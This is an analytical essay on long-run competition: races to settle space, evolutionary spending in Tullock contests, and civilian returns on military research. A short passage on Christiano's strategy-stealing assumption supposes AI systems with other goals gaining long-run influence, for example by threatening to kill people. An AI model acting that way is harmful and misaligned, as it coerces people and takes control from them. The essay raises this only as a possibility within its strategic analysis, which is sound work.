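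In the contest model with walls, a defender with a hundred-to-one advantage spends about 1 percent of what it is protecting, while one with a two-to-one advantage spends half. If each galaxy ends up under one power, the lower figure is the relevant one. If settlers from different powers reach the same galaxy at about the same time and divide it, each power would face rivals a few light years away, where its advantage is smallest.

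## Does a race to settle space use up the resources being raced for?

A race could use up almost none of the resources or nearly all of them. The loss is tiny if settlers can reach most places in one or two long flights from home. It could be very large if they have to advance in many short hops and can quickly turn each place they settle into fuel for the next hop. Published estimates of launch costs suggest the loss would be small, but they are not conclusive.

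### Why strong defense makes the race fiercer

When defense is strong, settled places are easy to hold, so powers benefit from settling them first. Suppose two powers race for an empty star system worth V, and let q be the chance that whoever arrives first keeps it. The first to arrive can expect qV and the latecomer (1 − q)V, so arriving first is worth the difference, (2q − 1)V. That is nothing if latecomers can seize the system half of the time, and 98 percent of the system's value if they can seize it only one time in a hundred.

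In Tullock's contest with decisiveness of 1, two rivals together spend half of what is at stake. Here that is zero when q = 0.5, 10 percent of V when q = 0.6, and 49 percent when q = 0.99. A race may be more decisive, because the faster of two reliable probes wins however small its lead. When q = 0.99, the rivals might then spend almost all of the 98 percent of V at stake, using what they save on guarding their homes to reach new ones.

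But racers can burn only what they already own. Two powers with one star each cannot use up half a galaxy's resources in a race to settle it. How large the waste can grow depends mainly on whether settlers can also burn what they win along the way.

### Hanson's frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race to settle space in which the settlers use up the resources they are racing for. A "seed" is a self-reproducing craft that lands at an "oasis", a place with concentrated resources, such as a star, and grows into a colony that launches new seeds. The first seed to land at an oasis gets it, and nobody can enforce a claim to an empty one. In a mailing-list discussion that year, Hanson explained that enforcement would be hard because colonists at the front already travel at the fastest speed they can sustain, so the resources needed to catch anyone who gets ahead grow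 roughly exponentially with the lead.

The number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found, if it finds empty oases, is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources it has available for seeds at launch, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. A longer stay raises R but delays the next generation. A longer flight covers more ground but raises A.

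Competition at the front pushes G, the number of successors each colony founds, down to 1. If colonies there founded more than one each, some could leave a little sooner or aim a little farther, still replace themselves, and pull ahead.

In an invented example, colonies in one lineage grow for 100 years, then launch 1,000 seeds at 90 percent of light speed toward oases 50 light years away, and 10 arrive. This lineage advances 50 light years every 156 years. Colonies in a rival lineage launch after 80 years with only 100 seeds, and one arrives. The rival advances 50 light years every 136 years, so after 100,000 years it is about 4,700 light years ahead, even though it loses 99 of every 100 seeds.

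Colonies at the front would also devote a lot of resources to making their seeds tougher. Hanson calculated that if the danger is the same in every light year, a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones. In most cases a colony would launch nearly all its capital at once, when local growth slowed. The few colonists left behind would hurry to catch up with the front instead of building anything lasting.

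### What the front leaves behind

Hanson gives no estimate of the share of resources lost and predicts that large amounts survive, although his paper's title suggests a near-total loss. He wanted to explain how settlers could have passed through our part of the galaxy without visibly changing it. A survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun had found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1 percent of each star's light. Hanson compared the front of the settlement wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. A 1999 message, *Burning Cosmic Commons*, gives the example that if seeds grew faster in comets than in asteroids, a passing wave might leave many asteroids and few comets.

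*Against the Empire* (2008) takes a darker view, in which expansionist civilizations leave a largely exhausted volume of space behind an expanding industrial front.

How much a race uses up depends on how quickly a colony can turn local resources into seeds for new colonies. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years. A colony that captured all its light for 100 years and then left would have used a hundred-millionth of the star's lifetime output, but one that could break up the star and feed it to a black hole in the same time could use up nearly the whole star.

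Later settlers could still use what the first wave leaves behind. Hanson's 1998 paper allows for a slower second wave that lives on resources the first one rejected. This second wave would reach less than half as much space if it moved at less than 79 percent of the first wave's speed. When another member of the mailing list suggested that squatters would soon follow the pioneers, Hanson found this plausible but had not modeled it.

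Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* gave those who stay behind a much larger part. A lineage can occasionally leave a tiny share of its capital at an oasis and remain competitive at the front for a long time. The colonists who stay would develop the oasis, send seeds to abandoned neighbors, and fill a region that would otherwise be dead. Hanson also assumes that conquering even a moderately developed oasis takes more resources than it yields, so the first settlers can hold their place indefinitely. This defensive advantage makes the race for the front fiercer, but also lets those behind the front use what is left without fear of invasion.

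Cooperation could also cut the waste. Hanson describes "threads" of allied colonists who avoid aiming two seeds at the same oasis, so they lose seeds to crowding only along the thread's outer surface.

Hanson estimated at least a 5 percent chance that these assumptions fit at least 5 percent of our descendants. One assumption is that no seed can reliably and quickly cross a million light years in a single voyage. If one could, settlers could skip most of the stops where Hanson's colonies burn their resources.

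### The price of haste

A probe's launch energy, (γ − 1)mc², rises steeply near the speed of light.

| Speed | Launch energy (multiples of mc²) | Time to cross 100,000 light years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.29 | 111,111 years |
| 0.99c | 6.09 | 101,010 years |
| 0.999c | 21.4 | 100,100 years |
| 0.9999c | 69.7 | 100,010 years |

Travelling at 0.99c instead of 0.9c takes 4.7 times as much energy and shortens the trip by 9 percent. Travelling at 0.999c instead of 0.99c takes 3.5 times as much energy and shortens the trip by less than 1 percent. A settler without rivals would have little reason to use the extra energy to reach 0.999c. A settler racing a rival might, because arriving 910 years earlier on a trip of 100,000 light-years could mean keeping the whole system.

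Even so, speed alone cannot use up much of the resources at stake. Launching a 1,000-ton probe at 0.999c takes about 2 × 10^24 joules, which the Sun gives off in a two-hundredth of a second. Spending even 1 percent of the Sun's lifetime output on that probe would mean raising its Lorentz factor, γ, to about 10^19. Ordinary matter fails at a far lower γ. In *Space races* (2018), Anders Sandberg calculated that interstellar gas would heat a one-meter cube to the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12. A rod one meter long with a front of one square centimeter could reach a γ of 96.

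Braking can take more energy than launching. If a probe brakes with a perfect rocket, one that turns all its fuel into light, it must start with 4.4 times its final mass to stop from 0.9c and 14 times to stop from 0.99c. Launching it at 0.99c therefore takes 15 times as much energy as launching it at 0.9c, compared with 4.7 times if it carried no braking fuel. With the fusion rocket in Sandberg's paper, the higher speed takes about 90,000 times as much energy. The probes in Millidge's *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) avoid most of this extra energy use by braking with a magnetic sail.

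Some of the haste would be worthwhile even without competition, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Millidge estimates that probes at 0.9c could reach 72 percent of the volume that light could, while probes at 0.99c could reach 97 percent. A single authority that wanted those galaxies would also launch fast probes. Competition accounts only for the resources used on the extra speed and extra probes that rivals add.

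### Long flights and few generations

In earlier work, Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong proposed sending probes directly from one solar system to every reachable galaxy, where each would build more probes and settle the local stars. This takes so few generations that selection for speed has little time to act. It also takes little energy compared with the billions of galaxies the settlers would gain. Millidge would launch 100 or 1,000 probes per galaxy to allow for losses, or trillions in all. At 50 tons each, launching a trillion probes would take about half a year of the Sun's output at 0.9c and about eight years at 0.999c.

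By Sandberg's formula, turning one solar system entirely into probes and launch energy would send 54,000 tons of probes at 96 percent of light speed to each of the 10^22 stars in the reachable universe. (The paper prints a tenth of this figure, apparently by a slip.)

Sandberg also considered two groups racing from the same starting point. If each can see what the other is doing, the richer group wins by answering each of its rival's probes with a slightly faster one, so the poorer group has little reason to spend much. Secrecy gives the poorer group a chance, because that group can surprise its rival with a few very fast probes.

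Racing starts to use up a lot of resources once both sides have reached the highest speed their probes can survive. Extra probes are then "lottery tickets", and Sandberg accepts that they could in principle consume any amount of resources. If every probe is equally likely to arrive first, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the probes, as in Tullock's contest with a decisiveness of 1.

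Racers can also use up some of the resources they are competing for. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources flies directly to a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival has fewer resources and would need 361 years by the direct route. If the rival first harvests nearby systems and uses those resources to travel faster, it can arrive after 214 years. To win, it must harvest for at least 7 years but no more than 40.

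Gathering the energy for a faster launch takes little space, because the radius of the harvested region grows only with the cube root of the energy needed. Raising γ from 2 to 100 million would require harvesting a region 464 times as wide, containing 100 million times the resources. If the launch at γ = 2 used up one solar system, the faster one would use up about a thousandth of the stars in a galaxy like ours. Sandberg concludes that reaching high speeds uses up a very small share of the space it opens up.

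Sandberg worries more about what settlers do after they arrive. If resources are worth far more in the distant future, using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30. Distant settlers would be beyond anyone's control, so any rules against early use would have to be in place before they left. An owner with strong defenses would at least not need to use up resources before someone else took them.

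A civilization that cares about welfare need not lose much to one that only wants to expand. It can race just as hard until there is nothing left to claim, then use what it holds to support good lives. Its main handicap is the added mass of the instructions for its probes to stop racing. One extra gram on a 50-ton probe traveling at 0.9c would delay it by about 30 years over 10 billion light years, and 0.000002% more launch energy would remove the delay. Because the reachable universe is finite, such a small handicap need not become decisive, as it eventually would in an endless one.

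By this argument, the civilization keeps its share of space, but the race can still use up a lot of resources, because until the end of the race the civilization has to burn about as much as its rival does.

### Pressure at the border

The computer engineer Wei Dai (1998) suggested on the same mailing list that the pressure for speed might exist only where unrelated settlers meet. If each region belonged to settlers of common descent who respected one another's claims, they would concentrate their resources on its border and leave the interior relatively untouched. The interior could be most of the space. If two powers divided a sphere 15 billion light years in radius, only 1 percent of it would lie within 100 million light years of their border.

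Hanson objected that a whole region would fear falling behind its neighbors and might therefore use up the resources in its interior to support its border. He later doubted that interiors would stay untouched for long, but said that someone would need to work out a model.

The speed of light limits how much the interior can help the front, and the faster the front moves, the less help can reach it from far behind. A beam of energy sent from a million light years behind the front takes 10 million years to catch up if the front moves at 0.9c, and 100 million years if it moves at 0.99c.

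The question came up again in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, a 2026 exchange on the forum LessWrong. Dai argued that settlement resembles a tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking more than is good for the group. Ryan Greenblatt replied that a very small fraction of resources would be enough to send an enormous number of probes at close to maximum speed, so using more would not help. Greenblatt was not very confident and had not studied the matter closely.

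Dai answered with a small model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, which they divide in proportion to what they spend. Each spends half of what it owns, so together they lose a quarter of the two galaxies. This result depends on the prize being no larger than what the players already own. If they competed for 100 galaxies, each would spend everything it had, but together they would lose only one galaxy out of 101.

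Dai also considered a case where no probe could usefully fly more than about ten times the distance between neighboring galaxies, and settlers could quickly convert stars into energy with small black holes. Colonies in the middle would then still have unclaimed targets within range and the fuel to race for them, which would restore the many generations in Hanson's model.

### From a small loss to a near-total one

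A simple calculation shows how these assumptions combine. Suppose settlers spread outward from the center of a sphere in h equal hops, and everyone except those in the last shell burns a fraction f of the local resources to launch the next hop. The last settlers burn nothing, because there is nowhere left to go. The share of all resources lost is

f × (1 − 1/h)³

| Hops (h) | Loss if settlers burn everything (f = 100%) | Loss if they burn 1% (f = 1%) |
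|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost none | almost none |
| 2 | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 97% | 1% |

With a single hop, only the home system burns resources. Beyond about ten hops, additional hops change the loss little, and it depends almost entirely on f.

The proposals differ in the number of hops they require. Sandberg and Armstrong's plan needs only one flight to each galaxy and one more to most of its stars. With Dai's limit on range, settlers would need about 130 hops to reach the edge of the reachable universe, if it holds ten billion evenly spaced galaxies. Traveling from the center to the edge of a single galaxy like the Milky Way in hops of 50 light years would take about a thousand hops.

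Cheap launches do not guarantee that f is small. In Tullock's contest, rivals spend the same total whatever the price of a ticket, because they buy more when tickets are cheaper. Low launch costs keep the loss small only if extra probes soon stop improving a racer's chances.

How much of the contested resources a race to settle space uses up depends on how dangerous the flights are. A colony that waited to harness a whole galaxy before launching would need at least 100,000 years to spread across it. If a rival's first few probes would probably arrive safely, that delay would lose the race, so colonies would launch early from a single star and leave almost all the galaxy's other resources unburned. If nearly every probe were destroyed on the way, the waiting colony could win by using the galaxy's resources to launch vastly more of them.

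Sandberg found little between these cases, because the number of probes needed for one to survive grows exponentially with distance. A flight twice as long as the typical distance between fatal collisions needs about 7 probes, while one twenty times as long needs almost 500 million. Better shielding or emptier routes could therefore turn a very wasteful race into one that uses few resources.

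## Does competition favour agents that put security first?

Competition favours agents that put security first while powers can still gain by conquest or by settling empty space. Once they can neither conquer one another nor claim anything new, competition has much less influence on what they want, although rare disasters could still eliminate careless powers over billions of years.

### How a cost could become a change of goals

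The worry is that in a long rivalry, powers that spend on anything besides survival and growth shrink relative to those that do not, until agents with no other aims own nearly everything. The loss would then be larger than any defense budget, because no one would be left to put the resources saved on defense to better use.

A power that grows slightly more slowly than another can fall far behind if growth lasts long enough, though the relative gap stops widening when growth stops. Suppose two powers start with equal wealth. One grows by 1 percent a year, and the other, which spends a tenth of its surplus on music and parks, grows by 0.9 percent. The first doubles its wealth relative to the second about every 700 years. By the time the first has multiplied its wealth by 10^22, roughly the number of stars in the reachable universe, it has more than 150 times as much as the second.

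Rivals can change through selection (some shrink or disappear), imitation, or deliberate redesign of themselves and their successors. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes how farming spread through both selection and imitation. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and most people would probably not have chosen the change if asked.

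Redesign could work much faster, because a power can act on a forecast alone. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, pointed out that powers expecting to lose a competition might give up their less productive pursuits before any rival overtook them. Redesign may also be harder to undo. A power that has copied its neighbour's arms policy can drop it when the danger passes, but one that has removed its citizens' love of music may see no reason to restore it.

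### Bostrom's remedy and Assadi's alternatives

Bostrom described two ways this might happen among uploads, minds copied from human brains and run on computers. In one, uploads hire specialist modules for arithmetic, language and eventually decisions about their own lives, until the economy consists of efficient modules and no conscious being is left to enjoy it. In the other, workers stay conscious, but nonstop drudgery is most profitable, so play, art and friendship disappear. He predicted neither outcome, and saw no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution tends toward either one by default.

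Agents that keep such pursuits could lose their property and die out, or they could keep their numbers while their share of total wealth shrinks. Bostrom doubted that they could hold off their rivals forever. Even if they could, he thought the result would be a disaster, because others would take the space, sunlight and matter they might have used. Strong defenses protect what an agent already owns, so this loss depends on how much single-minded agents claim first, as in Hanson's frontier model.

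One remedy would be to stop single-minded agents from arising, but Bostrom thought this might require a completely static society. He preferred to change the incentives, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing conscious minds. A local power could adopt this policy alone, but it would lower that power's output, and less scrupulous powers would outgrow it. He concluded that only a singleton could control evolution.

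Bostrom also considered agents fighting over resources instead. Those with humane interests would not all be on the losing side, since alliances would form between agents with different goals. If allies could prove that their commitments were permanent, the winning coalition might guarantee its humane members' safety for ever. He regarded such a coalition as a kind of singleton, reached by an indirect route that wasted resources on arms, protection and casualties.

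Assadi allows for more ways to escape competitive pressure. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, whether or not the result is bad. A world government could prevent such a future by banning practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Strong coordination among many independent powers could also prevent it, as could a defensive advantage large enough for each power to ignore its competitors. For example, some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them by sea until shipping improved.

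If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least the probability that all three fail. Someone who gives each condition a 50 percent chance of failing, even if the others have failed, should therefore put it at 12.5 percent or more. Assadi does not defend a particular figure, but he argues that dismissing the possibility requires great confidence in at least one of the three conditions.

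He also suspects that selection could become stronger than it is today. Technology now changes so quickly that the best practices for one era go out of date before they spread everywhere. At technological maturity, this turnover would end, and selection would have enough time to spread the best practices. Maturity could also make a defensive advantage permanent, so it does not clearly favor either outcome.

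### What evolution does to spending in a contest

*Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) makes the claim precise for Tullock's contest, in which n rivals compete for a prize worth V. A level of spending is evolutionarily stable if no rival could do better than the rest by departing from it. At that level the rivals together spend mV, where m is decisiveness, while ordinary self-interested rivals together spend mV(n − 1)/n. For two rivals with m = 1, total spending equals the full value of the prize at the evolutionarily stable level and half that value under ordinary self-interest.

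The result takes four steps:

1. All n rivals spend g. One more dollar raises a rival's expected winnings by mV(n − 1)/(n²g).
2. Those winnings come from the other n − 1 rivals, so each of them loses mV/(n²g).
3. A self-interested rival counts only its own gain and stops when that gain equals one dollar. Total spending, ng, is then mV(n − 1)/n.
4. A rival selected for its lead over the average competitor benefits from its own gain and from the average competitor's loss, which add up to mV/(ng). Setting this equal to one dollar gives total spending of mV.

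With m = 1 and a prize of 100, two self-interested rivals spend 25 each, for an expected gain of 25 each. If one raises its spending to 50, it wins two times in three, but its expected gain falls to 16.7. Its competitor's falls further, to 8.3, which is half as much. Biologists call this kind of behavior spiteful. Once both spend 50, each has an expected gain of zero, and neither can cut back without falling behind the other.

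When m is above 1, the stable total spending exceeds the prize, V. With two rivals and m = 1.5, it is 150 percent of V. Leininger (2019) later argued in *Is it really Overdissipation?* that V is the wrong benchmark in nature, where the winner's gain comes out of what the losers could have had. Between two rivals, the difference between winning and losing is then 2V, and spending never exceeds that. Changing the benchmark does not change the amounts spent.

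With n rivals, evolution raises each rival's spending by a factor of n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two rivals, 1.11 for ten and 1.01 for a hundred. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, proved that the same factor applies when each rival joins the contest with a fixed probability. If joining costs money and rivals can choose whether to join, evolution also makes them join at least as often as self-interest would.

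Distance could weaken the effect further. If a hundred powers fight in separate pairs but each one's success depends on its standing among all hundred, hurting one neighbor barely improves that standing. By the same derivation, each would spend only about 1 percent more than a self-interested power. Each would again spend twice as much as a self-interested power if success depended only on standing within the pair, with the richer power eventually replacing the poorer.

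It is less clear that real rivals would ever reach the evolutionary outcome. Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, doubts that imitation would lead them there, because that outcome can require them to act against their own interests. With m above 1, for example, everyone would expect to lose money and would do better to stay out. People in laboratory contests often spend more than self-interest predicts, but this is weak evidence of spite. Gu and colleagues report several explanations for the overspending, and one experiment found impulsiveness to be the most important.

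### When nobody can conquer anybody

The contest above gives defenders no advantage. When defenders do have an advantage, evolution still raises spending on defence, but the total can remain small. If two rivals care only about their lead over each other, every dollar an attacker wins counts twice, once as its own gain and once as the victim's loss. Deterring an attack then costs 2V/k instead of V/k, where V is the value of the prize and k is the defender's advantage. With a hundred-to-one advantage, the cost rises from 1 percent of the prize to 2 percent.

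Strong defence also helps less warlike powers survive. If a power can keep itself safe by spending 1 percent of its output on defence, a neighbour that spends 10 percent on arms gains no territory and has less left to invest. The neighbour therefore falls behind while growth lasts. Under these conditions, competition favours powers that buy enough security and no more, rather than those that put security above everything else.

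A peaceful power could still struggle to defend itself if its rivals became far richer. If a neighbor with 150 times its wealth put 30 percent of its output into an attack, the defender would need to spend 4.5 percent of its own output to match it, assuming each unit of defense spending offsets a thousand units of attack spending. If each unit offset only a hundred, the defender would need to spend 45 percent. Bostrom's argument for a singleton therefore still has some force under defense dominance, but only if growth continues long enough to create such gaps in wealth.

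Over very long periods, rare events can also affect which powers survive. Suppose, using invented odds, that a careless power faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction every million years, and a more careful one faces half that. After a billion years, about 37 percent of the careless powers and 61 percent of the careful ones would survive. After ten billion years, a careful power would be about 150 times as likely as a careless one to have survived. Selection could therefore favour caution even where successful attacks almost never happen.

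### Can patient agents keep their goals?

Agents can spend heavily on security without valuing it for its own sake. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) applied a version of this idea to humans competing with AI systems that do not share their goals. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use a comparable one and gain about as much influence. They could decide later how to use it.

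The same reasoning applies to arming as to racing for space. A power that loves music can match its rivals' arms now and turn to music later. Powers with different goals would then behave alike, so selection would have no differences to act on. If music-loving powers start with 99 percent of all resources, they should end up with about 99 percent.

Christiano listed several ways the assumption could fail. For example, an AI could threaten to kill people, who might have no equally effective threat in return. In the discussion, he added that people might hand resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Wei Dai objected that humans might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith regards inherent disadvantages of good values as the hardest version of the problem.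 If a power refuses to threaten bystanders, for instance, no amount of patience will let it copy a rival whose safety depends on such threats.

Impatience is another exception. Christiano argued that people who care less about the distant future will have less influence over it, but that this gives their rivals only a one-time advantage. Dai replied that even a one-time loss could forfeit much of the universe's potential value. The size of the loss depends on how the impatient spend. A group that spends half its wealth at once and invests the rest as fully as its rivals falls behind by a factor of two and stays there. A group that spends part of its surplus every year keeps falling further behind until growth ends.

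As in a race to settle space, a power that matches its rival keeps its goals but loses the resources it spends on competing. In the two-rival contest with m = 1, a power that matched a spiteful rival could expect no net gain from the prize, so it might still love music but have little to spend on it. If defense took few resources, the power would keep nearly all of what it had.

Goals might also stop evolving if agents could copy them without error. Assadi suggests that AI systems could preserve complex values indefinitely, since they need not age or die, can correct errors in their own data, and could return to an earlier version if their goals drifted. Bostrom also thought that advanced agents could make copying errors negligible, but he was less sure that they could foresee the effects of learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules. As one safeguard, he proposed that an upload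 appoint a copy of itself with the authority to reverse any change the copy judged to be for the worse.

A larger problem with perfect copying, which Bostrom also noticed, is that it preserves the goals of agents who already want only to multiply. If such agents start with 1 percent of all wealth and double their wealth relative to everyone else's every 700 years, as in the earlier example, they own half of everything after about 4,600 years, even with no copying errors. Perfect copying therefore protects a mixture of goals only if something else, such as strong defenses and a lack of unclaimed space, stops one group from outgrowing the rest.

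### What Europe's wars can show

The best-known historical case of rivals reshaping one another is the growth of European states. The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote in *The Formation of National States in Western Europe* (1975) that "war made the state, and the state made war." Rulers who wanted to fight needed money, so they built up tax offices and treasuries, which made larger wars possible. Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, which means the number halved roughly every 90 years on average.

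The history of European states is good evidence that competition can remake organizations without anyone planning the result. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly argued that rulers preparing for war created national states largely as a by-product. Trading cities hired soldiers with borrowed money, while rulers of poor farming regions took men and grain by force. States such as France and Britain, which combined wealth with coercion, eventually won wars on a scale that forced others to adopt similar institutions.

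But Europe's small states disappeared because larger ones could absorb them, so their fate is a poor guide to powers that nobody can conquer. Some disappeared through royal marriages, inheritance or national unification, which had causes besides military weakness. Selection and imitation are hard to tell apart here too, because the survivors copied one another's armies and taxes while their neighbours were disappearing.

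The states that survived also came to pursue goals other than security. Rulers had to bargain with their subjects for taxes and soldiers, and Tilly traced how those bargains drew governments into providing civilian services, which most governments came to spend more on than their militaries. It would be surprising for selection for war to produce welfare states unless healthy and educated citizens also make a state stronger. If they do, competition may preserve some of what people value, but only while it helps states compete.

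Many states too weak to defend themselves have survived since 1945. This fits the idea that competition selects less strongly for security when conquest is rare, but postwar norms and powerful allies probably protected those states more than any advantage of defense over attack did.

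## How much of security spending returns as useful technology?

Some security spending returns as useful technology, but estimates of the return for today's states range from almost nothing to more than the amount spent. At technological maturity there would be no new technology to gain, so savings would have to come from equipment that is also useful in peacetime.

The models of conflict count all arms spending as a loss. The net loss is that spending minus three returns: research that spreads to civilian use, equipment that is also useful in peacetime, and protection against natural hazards.

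### Research that spreads

Supporters of military research point to radar, jet engines, computers and GPS. Critics say that secrecy keeps discoveries from civilian firms, and that military projects employ scientists whom private firms would otherwise have hired. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested whether defense research displaces private research, using data on 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009.

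Moretti and colleagues predicted how much defense research money each industry would get by multiplying a country's total defense research budget by the industry's typical share, based on American and French data. They used predictions because governments may favor industries that are already thriving or struggling, which would make a simple comparison misleading. The total budget moves with wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government, so when it rises, aerospace gains far more than textiles for reasons that have little to do with either industry's prospects.

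"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" reports that a 10 percent rise in government-funded research led firms to spend 5 to 6 percent more of their own money on research. In American aerospace in 2002, about $3 billion of defense research led to about $1.9 billion of private research.

The extra private research also uses up money and scientists, so it reduces waste only if it raises productivity, the output an economy gets from given labor and capital. Moretti and colleagues estimate that the one-third increase in American defense research between 2001 and 2004 added only 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Several checks suggested that the results were not driven by firms doing research because a war scare led them to expect weapons orders.

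Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, followed the effects for longer. They examined every large postwar change in research funding at five American agencies, including the Defense Department and NASA, and tracked productivity for 15 years after those that seemed unrelated to the state of the economy. When civilian funding raised the government's stock of research by 1 percent, business productivity was about 0.2 percent higher after eight to 15 years, which implies returns of 140 to 210 percent.

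In one study, defense research brought no detectable lasting gain. For each dollar of defense research, the stock of private research first rose by up to 85 cents but later fell by up to 88 cents. Moretti and colleagues compared private research with government research from one year earlier, so they could have picked up the rise and missed the fall.

Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that defense research spreads less because militaries keep much of it secret and focus more on developing products than on basic science. But their defense estimates are imprecise, and some benefits may take more than 15 years to appear. The internet, for example, grew out of a Defense Department network of the late 1960s and did not reach most businesses until the 1990s.

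In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on every invention that the US Office of Scientific Research and Development funded during the Second World War. They found that this funding set off technology clusters across the country, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. The growth of these clusters does not show how much the whole country gained, because a cluster can draw inventors away from other places.

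Factories can also become more productive by filling large military orders. *Guns and Growth* (Ilzetzki, 2025) describes an archival study of American aircraft plants in the same war. When demand for aircraft rose by 1 percent, productivity rose by 0.4 percent within a year, and by more on production lines that were already running near capacity. But the plants mostly adapted their new methods from car makers, so civilian know-how was improving arms production. A study of aircraft plants also cannot show how much of the gain carried over to peacetime goods.

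### Can arms spending pay for itself?

The most favorable evidence comes from *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending* (Antolin-Diaz and Surico, 2025), which uses 125 years of American data to trace what happened after news that military spending was about to rise. Over 15 years, each extra dollar of government spending raised total output by $1.70 to $2. Since that output includes what the government bought, the rest of the economy gained $0.70 to $1. Taken at face value, this means American military buildups eventually cost civilians nothing.

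There are several reasons not to apply this to permanent rivals. The gains came through research, the only kind of public spending that was still significantly higher after ten years. Increases in public research spending without a war raised output even more. The long-run effects also become small and statistically insignificant if both world wars and the Korean War are excluded, though they persist if any one of the three is included. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because 125 years contain only about eight separate 15-year periods.

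Short-run gains are even less relevant to a permanent rivalry, because a power that arms forever cannot keep borrowing to put idle workers and factories to use. *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver, 2026) summarizes International Monetary Fund research on large defense buildups in 164 countries since the Second World War. Output typically rose by about as much as defense spending, so civilians gave up little at first. But the typical buildup lasted just under three years, and governments paid for it mostly by borrowing, which raised public debt by about 7 percent of output.

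Estimates of this return differ enough to change the conclusion. Ilzetzki's review suggests that temporarily raising military spending by 1 percent of output could increase long-run productivity by a quarter of a percent. If the increase in spending lasted one year and the productivity gain never faded, the gain would repay the extra spending in four years.

The industry estimates of Moretti and colleagues imply a much slower return. They found that raising defense research by 1 percent of an industry's value added would raise its annual productivity growth by about 0.08 percentage points. According to Ilzetzki, research takes 16 percent of American military spending. If the other 84 percent added nothing to productivity, a year's military outlay would take nearly 80 years to repay. This may be too pessimistic, because the estimate omits gains in other industries. But the outlay would never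 be repaid if defense research has no lasting effect on productivity, and Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates are too imprecise to rule that out.

### Would the money have gone to civilian research?

Even if military research pays for itself, rivalry is wasteful if the same money would have done more good in civilian laboratories. Skaperdas and Vaidya accept that violent conflict can have positive side effects. Ilzetzki notes that there are "more direct, and less militaristic, ways to fund knowledge acquisition". Fieldhouse and Mertens found higher returns for civilian research, which supports this objection.

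The usual reply, associated with the economist Vernon Ruttan, is that governments might never have spent the money without a threat. Ilzetzki similarly argues that voters and politicians support research more readily when it serves a clear mission. The United States spends ten times as much on research with a mission, mostly defense, as on open-ended research.

This reply has some historical support. The surges in public research that Antolin-Diaz and Surico identify coincide with the Manhattan Project, the Defense Department's research agency DARPA, the moon landing and Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defense program. All of these grew out of war or rivalry with the Soviet Union, even the moon landing, which counts as civilian research. American research funding has declined relative to the economy since the late 1960s, and Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute much of the decline to cuts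 Congress made once astronauts had reached the moon and the main nuclear forces were in place.

But governments also pay for research that has little to do with rivals. European Union countries spend more on open-ended research than on research with a mission, and the United States funds a great deal of medical research. When Fieldhouse and Mertens left NASA out of their analysis, the estimated gain from civilian research was about the same size, though less certain. Rivalry may therefore help raise money for research, but research can be productive without it.

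An example with invented numbers shows how far civilian benefits can justify defense research. Suppose a dollar of defense research eventually brings civilians $1.50 in benefits, and a dollar of civilian research brings $3. A government with no rivals could spend part of each dollar it saved on civilian research and return the rest to taxpayers, who would value each dollar at a dollar. It would produce more civilian benefit than the armed government if it put more than a quarter of the savings into research. If defense research returned less than a dollar in civilian benefits per dollar spent, the government with no rivals would do better even if it funded no research at all.

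The reply also applies only to the part of the budget that goes to research. In the United States, where research takes 16 percent of military spending, each dollar of defense research would have to bring civilians more than 6 dollars in benefits to repay the whole military budget. In the European Union, where the share is 4.5 percent, each euro would have to bring more than 22 euros.

### Equipment with a peacetime use

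Some security spending pays for things that are useful to civilians even if it produces no new knowledge. Ilzetzki mentions the American interstate highways, which some writers say the government built largely for military reasons. Trucks use them every day, so most of their value is civilian, while a missile in a silo has no civilian use.

The defenses of a mature civilization would differ in the same way. Its lasers could transmit power and its sensors could serve astronomy, but the most useful equipment may be the least secure. Lasers fed by collectors around a star could supply power continuously but are easy targets, while mobile lasers with their own fuel are safer but less suited to supplying power. Using hidden retaliatory forces or reserve factories in peacetime would reveal them.

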